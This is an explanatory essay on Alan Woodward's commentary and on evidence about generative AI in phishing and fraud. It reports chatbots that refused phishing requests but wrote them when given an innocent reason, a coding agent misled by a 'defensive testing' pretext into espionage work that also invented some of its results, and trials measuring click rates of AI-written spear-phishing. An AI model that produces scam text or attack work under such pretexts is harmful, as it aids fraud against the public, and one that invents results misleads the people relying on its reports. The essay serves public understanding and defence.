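# Alan Woodward on generative AI, phishing and online scams

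## Woodward and phishing before ChatGPT

Alan Woodward is a British computer security specialist and visiting professor at the University of Surrey who regularly comments in the press on hacking, encryption and online crime, including phishing. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. For years, government agencies and consumer groups taught people to look for mistakes in spelling, grammar and phrasing in these messages. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can write without such mistakes. How much this helps criminals depends partly on how much the mistakes had protected people, and the evidence from before ChatGPT that they did is weaker than the advice suggests.

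### From signals intelligence to the press

Woodward came to security from physics. According to his official University of Surrey biography, *Professor Alan Woodward*, his interest in computers began with an undergraduate project in the early 1980s on gamma-ray bursts, which needed a computer to process the signals. He then did postgraduate research at Southampton on filtering and recovering signals. A UK government agency later asked him for help with a signal it could not recover or decrypt. Woodward told Hill in *Interview Professor Alan Woodward* that he recovered it and the agency offered him a job.

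Woodward described some of his next work to Muncaster in 2023, in *Getting to know Professor Alan Woodward*. He said he had recovered overhead images for Defence Intelligence, including poor pictures of Chernobyl in April 1986, and then intercepted underwater communications. He later worked with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on how adversaries had got into British systems and how Britain could get into theirs. He moved to the IT consultancy Logica in the early 1990s and left in 1997 to help build a smaller firm, Charteris, which floated on the London Stock Exchange in 2000. Looking back on the large systems of those years, he told Hill that the tricks had changed more than the underlying methods, and that the common factor was that "people were in the loop".

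Europol, the European Union's police agency, made Woodward one of three outside advisers who helped it assess online crime. The University of Surrey lists him as a contributing author to four of the agency's annual assessments, from 2014 to 2017, and Europol thanked him as a member of the advisory board in its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2016* (2016). His post at Surrey is part-time, and he runs practical sessions, on penetration testing for example, rather than teaching whole courses.

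In Infosecurity Magazine's 2018 *Q&A*, Woodward complained that academic papers take too long for such a fast-moving field. He said this was why he turned to social media and news outlets, where a warning reaches many people quickly. He has written for the BBC, Scientific American and The Conversation, and journalists ring him when a security story breaks. The publications that Surrey lists for him range from steganography (hiding a message inside other data) to satellite networks, but judging by their titles, none is an experiment on phishing. His claims about scams are therefore informed judgement and need checking against other people's measurements.

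### One email, from the mailing list to the theft

Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means getting into a system or account by deceiving people instead of defeating the technology. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, distinguishes two kinds in its guidance for organisations, *Phishing attacks*. Mass campaigns go indiscriminately to millions of inboxes. In spear-phishing, the attacker targets a particular person or organisation and uses facts about them in the message.

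Woodward gave a good example of bulk phishing in *The 12 cyber-scams of Christmas*, a BBC article from December 2013. Someone is ordering gifts from a well-known website when they receive an email that appears to come from that site. It says there is a problem with their last order and asks them to "click here".

The sender of such an email hardly chooses his targets. He has a list of addresses and no idea who has ordered what, but among millions of people in December a great many are waiting for a parcel, and the message will seem convincing to them. Woodward said bogus technical support calls work the same way, because a caller who rings enough people will reach one who is struggling with a new laptop at that moment. This approach makes the messages vague. A leaflet from the NCSC, also called *Phishing attacks* (2020), told readers to be wary of greetings such as "valued customer", since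 they can mean that the sender does not know the recipient.

Next the sender needs a fake shop and some text. The shop was easy to set up well before generative AI. Criminals could readily obtain phishing kits, ready-made copies of professional-looking sites that took little technical skill to install, according to the online chapter on social engineering in Europol's *IOCTA 2016*. Logos and sender addresses are easy to copy or forge. The sender more often had to supply the text himself, and most of the language errors came from there.

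The email then goes through a filter. According to the NCSC, filters can block messages by the sender's IP address, domain name, public lists of known spam sources, attachment type and malware scans. A mail system can also follow DMARC, a setting that lets a domain's owner ask other systems to quarantine or reject mail that forges the domain's name. None of these checks depends on how the email is written. Some filters also score the wording, so a misspelled brand or garbled subject line could count against a message. Even then, a badly written email might pass if it came from a clean address, and one from a blacklisted computer would be blocked however well it was written.

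When a phishing email gets past the filter, the reader can still notice something wrong in the subject line or sender's name, the body of the message, or the address and text of the linked site. Many readers ignore the email before getting that far, but enough continue for phishing to work. Europol's *iOCATA 2015* (2015) cited research in which 23% of recipients opened phishing messages and 11% went on to open the attachments.

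The customer types a password into the fake site, and the criminal who receives it can log in to the real account or sell the details. If the bank asks for a second code, the criminal needs that too. In 2014 Dutch and Belgian police arrested 12 suspected members of a ring that combined phishing with phone calls. According to Europol, the group posed as financial institutions and tried to trick customers into giving up the details it needed to make transactions from their accounts, including one-time passwords from their bank's authenticator.

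Spear-phishing changes the start of this chain much more than the end. *Spear Phishing* (2013), from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), sets out the steps. The attacker first collects staff contact details, organisation charts, job descriptions and project names from public websites and social media, and guesses any missing email addresses from the usual pattern of first name, dot, surname. He then writes a message that seems to come from a trusted contact and attaches a file the target will want to open, such as a document about a pay award. This takes time for each victim, so criminals had reason to reserve it for targets worth the trouble. In CEO fraud, a variant where the attacker poses as a senior manager and asks for an urgent transfer, Europol found that attackers used the company's own vocabulary and followed its procedures. Messages prepared this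 carefully are unlikely to contain spelling mistakes.

### Why the mistakes were there, and how much they helped

The usual explanation for the poor writing in phishing emails was that they came from abroad, but this accounts for only some senders. The NCSC's *Avoiding phishing attacks* (2018) told the public that many phishing scams originate overseas and often have poor spelling, grammar and punctuation. Senders who relied on early machine translation also produced sentences that no native speaker would write. But Europol observed in 2015 that phishing often came from countries that shared the victims' language, as when offenders in French-speaking North Africa targeted people in France. It also observed that quality had been rising for several years because criminals were paying for professional web design and translation.

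Effort probably mattered as much as fluency. Suppose a million copies reach inboxes and one reader in ten thousand gives up a password. The sender then has a hundred accounts. Careful proofreading might add a few more, but sending another batch of emails would do the same with less work. Crude emails may also have helped scammers. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that they select the most credulous victims, an argument Reid (2019) passed on to staff and students at St Andrews in *The clever reason scammers can’t spell*.

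The presence of errors in phishing emails doesn't show that readers used them to spot fraud, but people believed they did. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), every participant reported judging emails by how professional they looked, including their spelling. One caught a web address that used "rn" to imitate an "m". But judging emails by their appearance also helped the criminals. Another participant trusted a phishing email because it had the kind of contact links a reliable company would include. A third noticed that an Amazon receipt named no product but would still have clicked because the rest looked right.

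*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports a university trial that came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers sent test emails containing deliberate clues, such as spelling errors, and recorded the click rate, the share of recipients who followed the link. The rate was high despite the clues. The researchers suspected that the clues were not decisive for many users, but rightly called this speculation because they had no emails without clues for comparison. The trial therefore can't show how many more people would have clicked on a flawless message, though the high click rate makes it hard to believe that bad spelling was stopping most recipients.

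In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed phishing attacks from beginning to end and found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims. If harm is that concentrated, the clumsiness of the average scam email, which people remember and joke about, is a poor guide to how the money was lost. Europol had already said in the 2016 chapter that intended victims could not always rely on poor grammar, spelling and punctuation to recognise a fraud. Woodward sat on the advisory board for that assessment, but the statement is Europol's, and there is no sign of who drafted it.

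### Woodward's scam articles of 2012 and 2013

Woodward had been writing about scams for a general audience under his own name since at least December 2012, when the BBC's *Viewpoint* column published his piece "How hackers exploit 'the seven deadly sins'". It begins by claiming that social engineering is behind the vast majority of successful hacking and is an old-fashioned confidence trick. The seven sins are the human traits the trick relies on: apathy, curiosity, gullibility, courtesy, greed, diffidence and thoughtlessness.

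Some of these involve general carelessness with security. Apathy means assuming that somebody else has taken care of it. Woodward's example is the hotel guest who sets a code on the room safe but never checks whether the manufacturer's override code, nearly always 0000 or 1234, still works. Curiosity made most visitors to a colleague's website press a button labelled "Do Not Press". Greed leads people to download free software with something nasty inside.

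The other four bear directly on phishing and phone scams. Woodward describes gullibility as a tendency everyone has to accept appearances. If an email has the correct logo and an apparently correct address, people may take it for real however silly its instructions are. Courtesy keeps them on the line with a stranger who claims to be from the bank. Diffidence stops them asking "IT support" for proof of identity before they hand over a password, and thoughtlessness leads them to click a link too quickly.

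Woodward had a remedy for each of these, usually a check. He advised readers to hover the cursor over a link for a few seconds to see where it leads. If the bank called, they should hang up and phone back, preferably from a mobile, because a caller could hold a landline open and answer the return call himself. This callback advice is an early case of independent verification, which means checking a request through a number, address or app that did not come from the message. To help readers remember all this, he ends the article with a rule that they should assume nothing, believe no one and check everything.

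The BBC article of the following year puts phishing first in its list of twelve scams. The others include fake virus checkers, bogus software upgrades, charity appeals after Typhoon Haiyan, insecure public wi-fi and, listed last as the nastiest, phone calls from people offering technical help. Woodward was less hopeful than a year before that visible signs would give phishing away. He warned that logos, email addresses and "even the link" might look genuine, so readers should check twice and click once. On shopping sites, they should look for the padlock in the browser and click on it to see who had registered the site. The article ends by explaining that scams work because "Context is everything", and a message that seems relevant, useful or personal is much more likely to succeed.

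Neither article mentions spelling or grammar, though official and consumer advice of the time often did. Three months before the Christmas article, CPNI suggested that employees ask whether anything was unusual about an email's tone, spelling or urgency. In March 2020, Which?'s *Coronavirus scams* (2020) still listed grammar among the things to watch for, along with unsolicited messages and an urgent tone. Woodward's advice did not depend on the criminal writing badly, but two short newspaper-style pieces are too little evidence that this was a considered position. He may have thought the warning about language errors too well known to repeat.

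Hovering over a link reveals the true address, but a reader in a hurry can miss an "rn" in place of an "m". Phoning the supposed sender avoids this problem, as long as the number doesn't come from the message.

Two other pieces show Woodward's concern about how attackers use personal information. In The Conversation's *If South Korea’s nuclear plant staff are vulnerable*, written in December 2014 after hackers stole plans from a nuclear operator, he argued that the people running the plant were its weakest link. An attacker who knows who uses which computers, in which department and at what times can design a deception for those particular people. The University of Surrey's *10 top tips for staying safe online this Christmas*, an undated list by Woodward and his colleague Steve Schneider, advised readers to delete anything unexpected and to keep personal details off social media, because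 hackers use them to gain people's trust. In both cases the attacker still had to gather the facts and write the message himself.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By repeating this prediction, it produces fluent writing in many languages. Scammers who wrote poor English, or who wrote it well but wanted to save time, could now ask for an email about a problem with an order and get a clean draft within seconds.

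## 2023 and 2024: warnings about AI-written scams

Warnings that criminals would use ChatGPT began within weeks of its release. Over the next year, police agencies, security companies and consumer groups mainly claimed that generative AI would remove language errors from scam messages, make the messages easy to personalise, and allow people with few skills to commit fraud. These claims should be considered separately because a gang that already writes good English gains nothing from corrected spelling but might gain a lot from personalising every email.

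Woodward's view from these two years is hard to trace. Kate O'Flaherty's April 2023 Observer article on chatbots and cybercrime, reproduced in CISO2CISO's *Cybercrime*, quotes other experts. In an interview with Muncaster that June, Woodward discussed the enormous number of attacks, the shortage of people with security skills and the failure of British police to use outside expertise. He also criticised the Online Safety Bill, which he thought would weaken encryption. Nothing in the interview concerns AI or phishing, and the University of Surrey lists no publications by him for 2023 or 2024. He often talks to journalists and may well have commented elsewhere, but there are no grounds for crediting him with any of the three claims at this stage. His articles of 2012 and 2013 come closest to the claim about personalisation, since he thought scams worked by seeming relevant to the reader.

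### Emails without mistakes

A scammer who writes poor English can ask a large language model in his own language for an email in English, or paste in a clumsy draft for correction, even if he can't judge the result. In March 2023 the NCSC's *ChatGPT and large language models* said this would probably help attackers who had technical ability but lacked language skills. Europol said that month that a basic grasp of English was now enough to impersonate an organisation realistically. Better-organised criminals had been paying for translation for years, and language models were a cheaper way to get it.

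O'Flaherty mentioned features of chatbot text that might replace the old warning signs. It can contain factual errors or outdated information, and its style is often bland and formulaic. The errors might give a scam away, but the blandness could make it more convincing, because official emails tend to be bland too.

In Which?'s *ChatGPT and Bard risk enabling new wave of convincing scams*, 54% of the 1,235 members surveyed said they looked for poor grammar and spelling to help them identify scam messages. These figures are self-reported, and Which? members are a self-selected group who presumably read more consumer advice than most. Still, the survey suggests that people had absorbed the advice to check for bad English, and that many would need a new habit if it stopped working.

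Which? then tested whether the chatbots would write the emails. Its *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams* reports that the free version of ChatGPT refused a direct request for a phishing email from PayPal but complied when the testers asked less directly. Both ChatGPT and Google's Bard produced convincing messages in the names of real businesses. It's hard to see how a chatbot could reliably prevent this by looking at the text alone, because companies often send genuine security alerts and a criminal can use the same wording.

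The Which? test involved no recipients, so it shows only that scammers could get the text. The British security company Darktrace had tried to find out whether scammers were using such text. Max Heinemeyer, its chief product officer, gave Fortune (2023) figures for the month after ChatGPT reached a million users in early December 2022. The number of attempted attacks on Darktrace's customers had hardly changed, but the share of phishing emails with malicious links had fallen from 22% to 14%, and the emails' average linguistic complexity had risen by 17%. Darktrace's working theory was that criminals were using ChatGPT to write emails convincing enough to work without a link or an infected attachment.

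The theory is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Darktrace measured the emails' language and inferred who, or what, had written them. The month it chose included Christmas and New Year, when the mix of scams may change anyway, and a few large campaigns could shift both averages. Darktrace also sells protection against such attacks. Datek's *AI chatbots making it harder to spot phishing emails, say experts* reproduces a Guardian article. By late March the Guardian was reporting there that bots were increasingly writing phishing emails, and that spam filters were less likely to catch the longer messages. That advantage would be limited, since many of the filters' checks don't depend on wording.

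The fall in links also matters because a sender who doesn't use a fake website to complete the scam usually needs the victim to reply, and someone then has to answer.

### What a personalised message costs

The NCSC explained in the same piece that a language model's data is typically static, but that users can get round this by adding information to their request, which it called prompt augmentation. Personalised phishing can work in this way. The model has no useful data about an accounts clerk in Leeds, but a criminal can supply the clerk's job title, the manager's name and a current project, and ask for an email that mentions them. The criminal can then write to a thousand clerks with almost no effort by changing the facts and repeating the request, but still has to find those facts.

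In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan thought facts about victims would also be easy to get, because data brokers collect and sell information about individuals. They argued that combining this information with a language model would give scammers a tool made for personalised fraud. They overstated the change in saying that only nation-states had once been able to target individuals, because ordinary criminals were already doing so in CEO fraud.

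Schneier and Raghavan focused more on what happens after the first email. They argued that scams run by people had always been limited mainly by the work of talking respondents into sending money, which can take weeks of messages, rather than by the number of people who respond. Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that crude emails pick out the most credulous victims also depends on how much work this takes.

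Herley asked why fraudsters who promised a share of a West African fortune so often said they were from Nigeria, when most readers would recognise the story at once. He treated the fraudster as having a classification problem. Among the people who reply, a few will eventually pay and the rest will become suspicious or lose interest. The fraudster can't tell them apart at the start, and he wastes any time he spends on people who never pay. An absurd email reduces that waste because sensible people delete it, and those who answer are much more likely to pay.

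This depends on the cost of labour. Suppose a fraudster can send either a polished email or a crude one to the same list, and each person who pays loses £1,000. His profit is the number of payers times £1,000, minus the number of replies times the cost of handling each one.

| Invented example | Polished email | Crude email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Income | £10,000 | £8,000 |
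| Profit if each reply costs £20 | −£10,000 | £7,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs £0.10 | £9,900 | £7,995 |

The polished email brings in £2,000 from two more payers, but also 950 more replies. It is therefore the better choice only if handling a reply costs less than about £2.10 (£2,000 divided by 950). A person paid to write messages all day will probably cost more than that for each correspondent. A chatbot that handles the early conversation could cost much less, and the fraudster would then have no reason to put sensible people off.

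The number of victims in the example rises only from eight to ten, although the profit from the polished email changes greatly. The example doesn't assume that a persuasive chatbot would also raise the share of people who pay, or that a gang that could once handle 50 conversations at a time would start thousands. With either change, cheap replies could do more damage.

Herley modelled what would be profitable, which doesn't establish that many scammers thought this way. His case was also about a ridiculous story. Spelling mistakes may serve the same purpose, but they could equally come from someone who can't spell. The argument hardly applies to a fake shop email that asks for a password, because the website collects passwords without any conversation, so the sender gains from every extra click and has little reason to write badly on purpose. ChatGPT's clean prose was immediately useful to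 that sender, whereas a romance or inheritance fraudster also needed ChatGPT to answer the replies.

The British security company Sophos said in *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023) that it had already seen scammers use AI in romance scams that steer victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. By Herley's reasoning, the savings should be largest in these scams because they depend on long conversations.

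### Fraud by people with few skills

Generative AI could lower the skill needed for fraud in two ways. It can do a task for a beginner, such as writing the code for a website, or it can explain the task and answer questions when something goes wrong. Either way, the beginner no longer has to learn the trade or pay an expert.

Sophos researchers demonstrated this by combining a simple online shop template with GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and other generative tools. They built a working fake store with AI-generated pictures, audio and product descriptions, along with a fake Facebook login and a checkout page for stealing card details. They could then make hundreds of similar sites within minutes. The company presented this as something scammers might do in future with minimal technical skill, though the system's builders were security professionals. Phishing kits had also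 been giving beginners ready-made websites for years. AI added variety, which makes the sites harder to recognise and block than identical copies.

On the same day in November 2023, Sophos published a second report, *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, with contrasting findings. Its researchers read discussions of AI on four criminal forums. Exploit and XSS are long-established Russian-language forums where members trade access to hacked systems and other illegal goods, Breach Forums specialises in leaked data, and Hackforums is an older English-language site. On two of the forums, the researchers found only about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the AI posts offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or ways round its safeguards. Sellers also advertised their own chatbots for criminals, which forum members often suspected were scams.

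The Sophos report is good evidence that criminals had not rushed to adopt AI in its first year, but it is less informative about phishing. The forums Sophos chose cater mainly to people who break into company networks, whose needs differ from those of people who send fake parcel notices. Someone who only wants a better email can ask ChatGPT for one without discussing it with anybody. The scepticism Sophos found may therefore reflect the views of hackers more than those of fraudsters.

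Two days later, LBC's *Generative AI ‘helping criminals create more sophisticated cyber attacks’* (2023) cited experts who said that criminals were already using the tools to make scams more convincing, and that AI was also helping defenders spot new threats. Both accounts could be true if a minority of scammers had started using AI for writing while most experienced hackers saw little benefit in it.

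In January 2024 the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency said AI would "almost certainly" increase their volume and impact, using the strongest term on British intelligence analysts' probability scale. It expected the least skilled attackers to gain the most in social engineering, though from a low base. Generative AI could already hold convincing exchanges with victims and write documents to lure them without the usual mistakes in translation, spelling and grammar. The NCSC thought that by 2025 people would struggle to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine, however much they knew about security.

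This statement was firmer than most from 2023 and covered all three claims, but it was still a forecast by analysts. Although the NCSC may have based it on secret intelligence, it published no count of AI-written scams that outsiders could check.

Generative AI improved deception more than it improved other parts of an attack. In June 2024, CETaS's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that generative AI couldn't independently create working malware. It couldn't find the software vulnerabilities that malware depends on, and it was poor at balancing stealth and function. CETaS expected it to increase the speed and scale of spear-phishing and of the research that precedes it, but over a longer period. AI has since become good at finding vulnerabilities, so the findings about malware apply only to mid-2024. They still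 help to explain why early concern centred on scams, since a fraudster needs a person to believe a message and the models of 2023 were best at writing fluent text.

### An early test of AI-written phishing

Most of the evidence so far concerned what the tools could write or what criminals thought of them. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) measured how recipients responded. They sent four kinds of phishing email to 112 participants, split into groups. The control group got generic emails, and the second group got emails that GPT-4 had written from a few facts about the recipients. The third group got emails the researchers had written by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting the mental shortcuts people use when deciding whether to trust a message. The fourth group got emails produced with both GPT-4 and the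 V-Triad. The researchers reported each group's click rate as a range.

| How the email was produced | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| By hand, using the V-Triad | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad | 43–81% |

Emails written by GPT-4 alone drew more clicks than the generic emails but far fewer than those handwritten by skilled people. The groups were small, though. If they were of equal size, each had 28 members, and one person's click moved the rate by more than three percentage points. GPT-4's lead over the generic emails would then be three to five people, which could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4 and the handwritten emails would be about ten people, which is less likely to be chance.

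The trial can't show how much language errors had protected anyone, because the GPT-4 emails were better written than the generic ones and also tailored to their readers. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to send the same tailored email with and without mistakes. The strong results for the handwritten emails fit Woodward's old view that context matters most. Participants' reasons for clicking or not clicking often contradicted one another, so a single warning sign probably wouldn't have worked for all of them.

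Heiding and colleagues also used four language models, including GPT and Claude, to judge whether emails were malicious. The models did this well and were sometimes more accurate than human readers, though often slightly less. A model could therefore flag a fluent email that fooled a person, based on the request it contained.

The paper's economic analysis may be more important than its click rates. Skilled social engineering already worked without AI, and the researchers' examples include a fraud that, years before ChatGPT, cost Facebook and Google $100 million. Heiding and colleagues argued that language models increase the incentive for phishing, especially spear-phishing, by reducing the work it takes. By this reasoning, a criminal could do well with emails less persuasive than an expert's if he could send many more for the same money.

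## 2025 and 2026: what trials and crime figures show

Woodward made a similar argument about labour in August 2026 in *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper written with Andrew Rogoyski, an AI specialist at Surrey. The paper is mainly about what countries should do if the United States or China cuts off their access to the most capable AI models. In a passage on the economics of cyber attacks, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit. They say fairly unsophisticated people can now rent a capable model to do work around the clock that once needed a team of experienced hackers.

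Woodward's views on AI-enabled fraud are still hard to trace after January 2025, and this paper is the closest source. He and Rogoyski write that until 2025 most documented misuse of language models involved helping human attackers with tasks such as improving phishing messages, translating and researching targets. This fits the claims that AI improves scam emails and makes them easier to personalise, but they summarise other people's evidence in one line and don't estimate how much the help mattered.

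The change Woodward and Rogoyski describe came with an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and linked to the Chinese state. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and got it to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The agent also invented some results, so people had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Attackers can get in that way without fooling anyone, whereas fraud takes other kinds of labour, such as researching victims and talking to them.

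### Automating the research and the email

In a second trial, published in late 2024, Fred Heiding and a team that included Bruce Schneier tested a tool they had built to research targets as well as write to them. It searched for information about each participant, drew up a profile and used a language model to write an email based on it. The team divided 101 people into four groups. The control group received arbitrary phishing emails, the second group received emails written by human experts, the third received emails the tool produced on its own, and the fourth received emails it produced with some human help.

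| Who produced the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control (arbitrary phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI tool alone | 54% |
| AI tool with human help | 56% |

The tool's research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and its profiles were inaccurate for only 4% of participants. This matters more than the quality of the prose, because a criminal using ChatGPT in 2023 still had to research his targets himself.

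The gap between the automated emails and the control is too large to put down to chance. If the groups were of equal size, about three people out of 25 clicked in the control group and 13 or 14 in the automated one. The tie with the human experts is much less certain, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by more than twenty percentage points in either direction. AI also caught up partly because the human-written emails did worse than in Heiding's previous trial, where at least 69% of recipients clicked. The participants or the emails may have been different.

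The trial is good evidence that software can carry out every step of spear-phishing up to the click. Like Heiding's previous trial, it can't separate the effect of clean language from that of personalisation.

### Emails to older volunteers

Heiding then worked with journalists on a test of less personal emails, published in September 2025. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters asked six popular chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the purpose was plain but complied when the reporters gave an innocent reason, much as in the Which? test two years earlier. The same request could also fail in one session and succeed in the next.

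The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine, from five of the chatbots, that seemed most likely to work. They and Heiding tested these on 108 older Americans, all unpaid volunteers. About 11%, or around twelve people, clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Nobody clicked on an email from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but there were too few clicks to rank the chatbots, and Reuters had not designed the trial to do so.

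For comparison, Reuters cited the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own employees in 2024 and fooled 5.8% of recipients. The AI emails look about twice as effective, but the two groups have little in common. Proofpoint's figure covers people at work, many of whom have presumably seen such tests before, and it averages over all sorts of emails, whereas the reporters chose their best nine. The Reuters sample was also small, and twelve clicks from 108 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Reuters reported no comparison with human-written emails, so the trial shows that chatbots can write scams that work on some older people, but not whether a competent human scammer would have done better or worse.

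The 11% is also far below the 54% that Heiding's automated tool achieved. The emails that Reuters describes, from a fake charity and a fake discount scheme, addressed older people as a group, while the tool wrote to each person individually. The difference fits Woodward's emphasis on context, but the participants also differed (Reuters describes those in Heiding's study, a year earlier, as university students), and nobody has tested both kinds of email on the same people.

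### What criminals were using it for

Some of the most direct evidence about real fraud comes from people whom gangs forced to work in scam compounds in South-East Asia. Three of them told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play a role and write believable answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand before he got out in April 2025. He said scammers used ChatGPT more than any other AI tool.

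Schneier and Raghavan thought the need for this labour had always limited scams. In these accounts, ChatGPT made the work easier but didn't replace the workers. A gang that holds people by force saves little in wages by automating their jobs, so it has less reason to automate than an employer who pays. The gang still benefits, because ChatGPT lets its workers talk to victims in languages they speak badly. Three witnesses can't show how common the practice was or how much money it brought in, but their evidence is better than most because they had done the work themselves.

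AI companies can also see some of this use. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that people were using Claude to make their messages more believable and that scammers were using AI at every stage of a fraud. The company said it had banned people it caught phishing. BMO, a North American bank, was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month, and the head of its cyberfraud unit was convinced that criminals were using AI to send them. He may well be right, but banks see only the emails that arrive, and the number of emails doesn't show whether criminals used AI.

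In April 2026, the University of Sussex's *Sophisticated AI-powered phishing attacks targeting education* (2026) passed on a warning from Jisc, which runs digital services for British universities, about a persistent phishing campaign against the sector. The notice contrasted the campaign with traditional phishing emails and their obvious spelling errors. This contrast is evidence that security staff now associate bad English with older scams, though an alert about one campaign can't show how many scams have changed.

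### Faster and cheaper break-ins

The NCSC updated its forecast in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims and to gain access through social engineering. It thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. The agency remained cautious about how much AI would help novices. It expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices "from a low base" to gather information and cause disruption.

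In January 2024 it had expected the least skilled attackers to gain the most in social engineering. It now expected the most significant advances in finding and exploiting software flaws. This change in emphasis probably reflects what newer models could do with code, and is not evidence that phishing had become less of a problem.

Later tests supported the concern about code. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC report from March 2026 on a simulated attack against a company network. Within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and an attempt cost about £65. In July the British and American government AI testing bodies reported on another simulated network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through. With their safeguards off, the strongest models completed the whole attack in six or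 seven attempts out of ten. Someone with little skill could soon buy a competent break-in attempt cheaply, if they could get such a model without its safeguards.

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That November, the NCSC still expected attacks to increase in scale. According to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the agency thought AI was highly likely to improve the efficiency of activities including social engineering, ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws.

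On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to automated hacking tools, originally built for security testers, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people without them, and cost little to run at scale. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

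The statement supports Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that AI is removing the limit set by skilled labour. But it concerns automated break-ins, so it can't show whether criminals sent more phishing emails or whether more people fell for them. Phishing could even decline as automated break-ins increase, because a criminal who can easily find an exposed server has less need to trick an employee out of a password.

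### From clicks to losses

The FBI puts losses to AI-related crime in 2025 at more than $893 million. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center compiles such figures from complaints that victims and others submit, so the total includes only cases that someone reported and where something in the report indicates that AI was involved.

Victims are fairly likely to recognise that AI was used when a fraudster clones a relative's voice or appears in a faked video call, since they may later learn that the real person never made the call. A well-written email gives no such clue. Victims become less likely to notice AI as it gets better at removing language errors, so the figure probably misses a great many scams of this kind. Some victims will also suspect AI where a person wrote every word, or will mention it because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment.

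Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not measure how much damage AI had added. Suppose a romance fraudster uses a chatbot to improve his English and takes $50,000 from someone. The full $50,000 would count as a loss to AI-related crime, though he might have got most of it with worse English. To estimate the extra harm, the FBI would need to know what the same criminals would have stolen without AI, and it can't learn that from complaints.

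The $893 million is less than a fifth of the $4.9 billion that Americans aged 60 and over lost to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data reported by Reuters. Phishing complaints from that age group rose more than eightfold that year. AI may have contributed, but ChatGPT was already available throughout 2023. Such a sudden jump could also come from a change in how people reported phishing or how the FBI classified complaints.

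Click rates are also a poor guide to losses. In the Reuters trial, Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked a link about a discount he said he didn't need. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The steps after the click can matter more than the click itself. Suppose 10,000 emails reach people's inboxes and 1,100 recipients (11%) click. If one in ten of those enters card details and banks stop 80% of the payments, 22 people lose money. An email that doubled the click rate would double the number of victims only if the extra people who clicked were as likely as the rest to enter their card details, and some of them would probably become suspicious at the fake website. If banks stopped 90% of the payments, the number of victims would fall to 11 with no change in the click rate.

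## How the defensive advice changed

Organisations that once told people to look for bad English now tell them not to rely on it. In *Am I more vulnerable to phishing attacks*, the University of Surrey warns its users that AI can write faultless emails tailored to the recipient, which makes the traditional signs unreliable. Which? gives a similar warning in *How to spot and avoid AI scams*, but still tells readers that most genuine companies address customers by name. That test is much weaker against a scammer with a leaked customer list.

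Woodward's University of Surrey profile lists one article since 2023 that gives advice on scams, *M&S cyber-attack*. He wrote it with Daniel Gardham, a lecturer in secure systems at Surrey, and The Conversation published it on 22 May 2025, a month after criminals attacked the retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S). The article is about SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number, and does not mention AI or language errors.

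### SIM-swap fraud

A SIM is the card or built-in chip that ties a phone to a number. When a customer loses a phone, the network moves the number to a new SIM. A criminal can request the same move by ringing the network and posing as the customer. He answers the security questions with facts from social media, or persuades staff to skip them by telling a sad story. The victim's calls and texts then go to the criminal.

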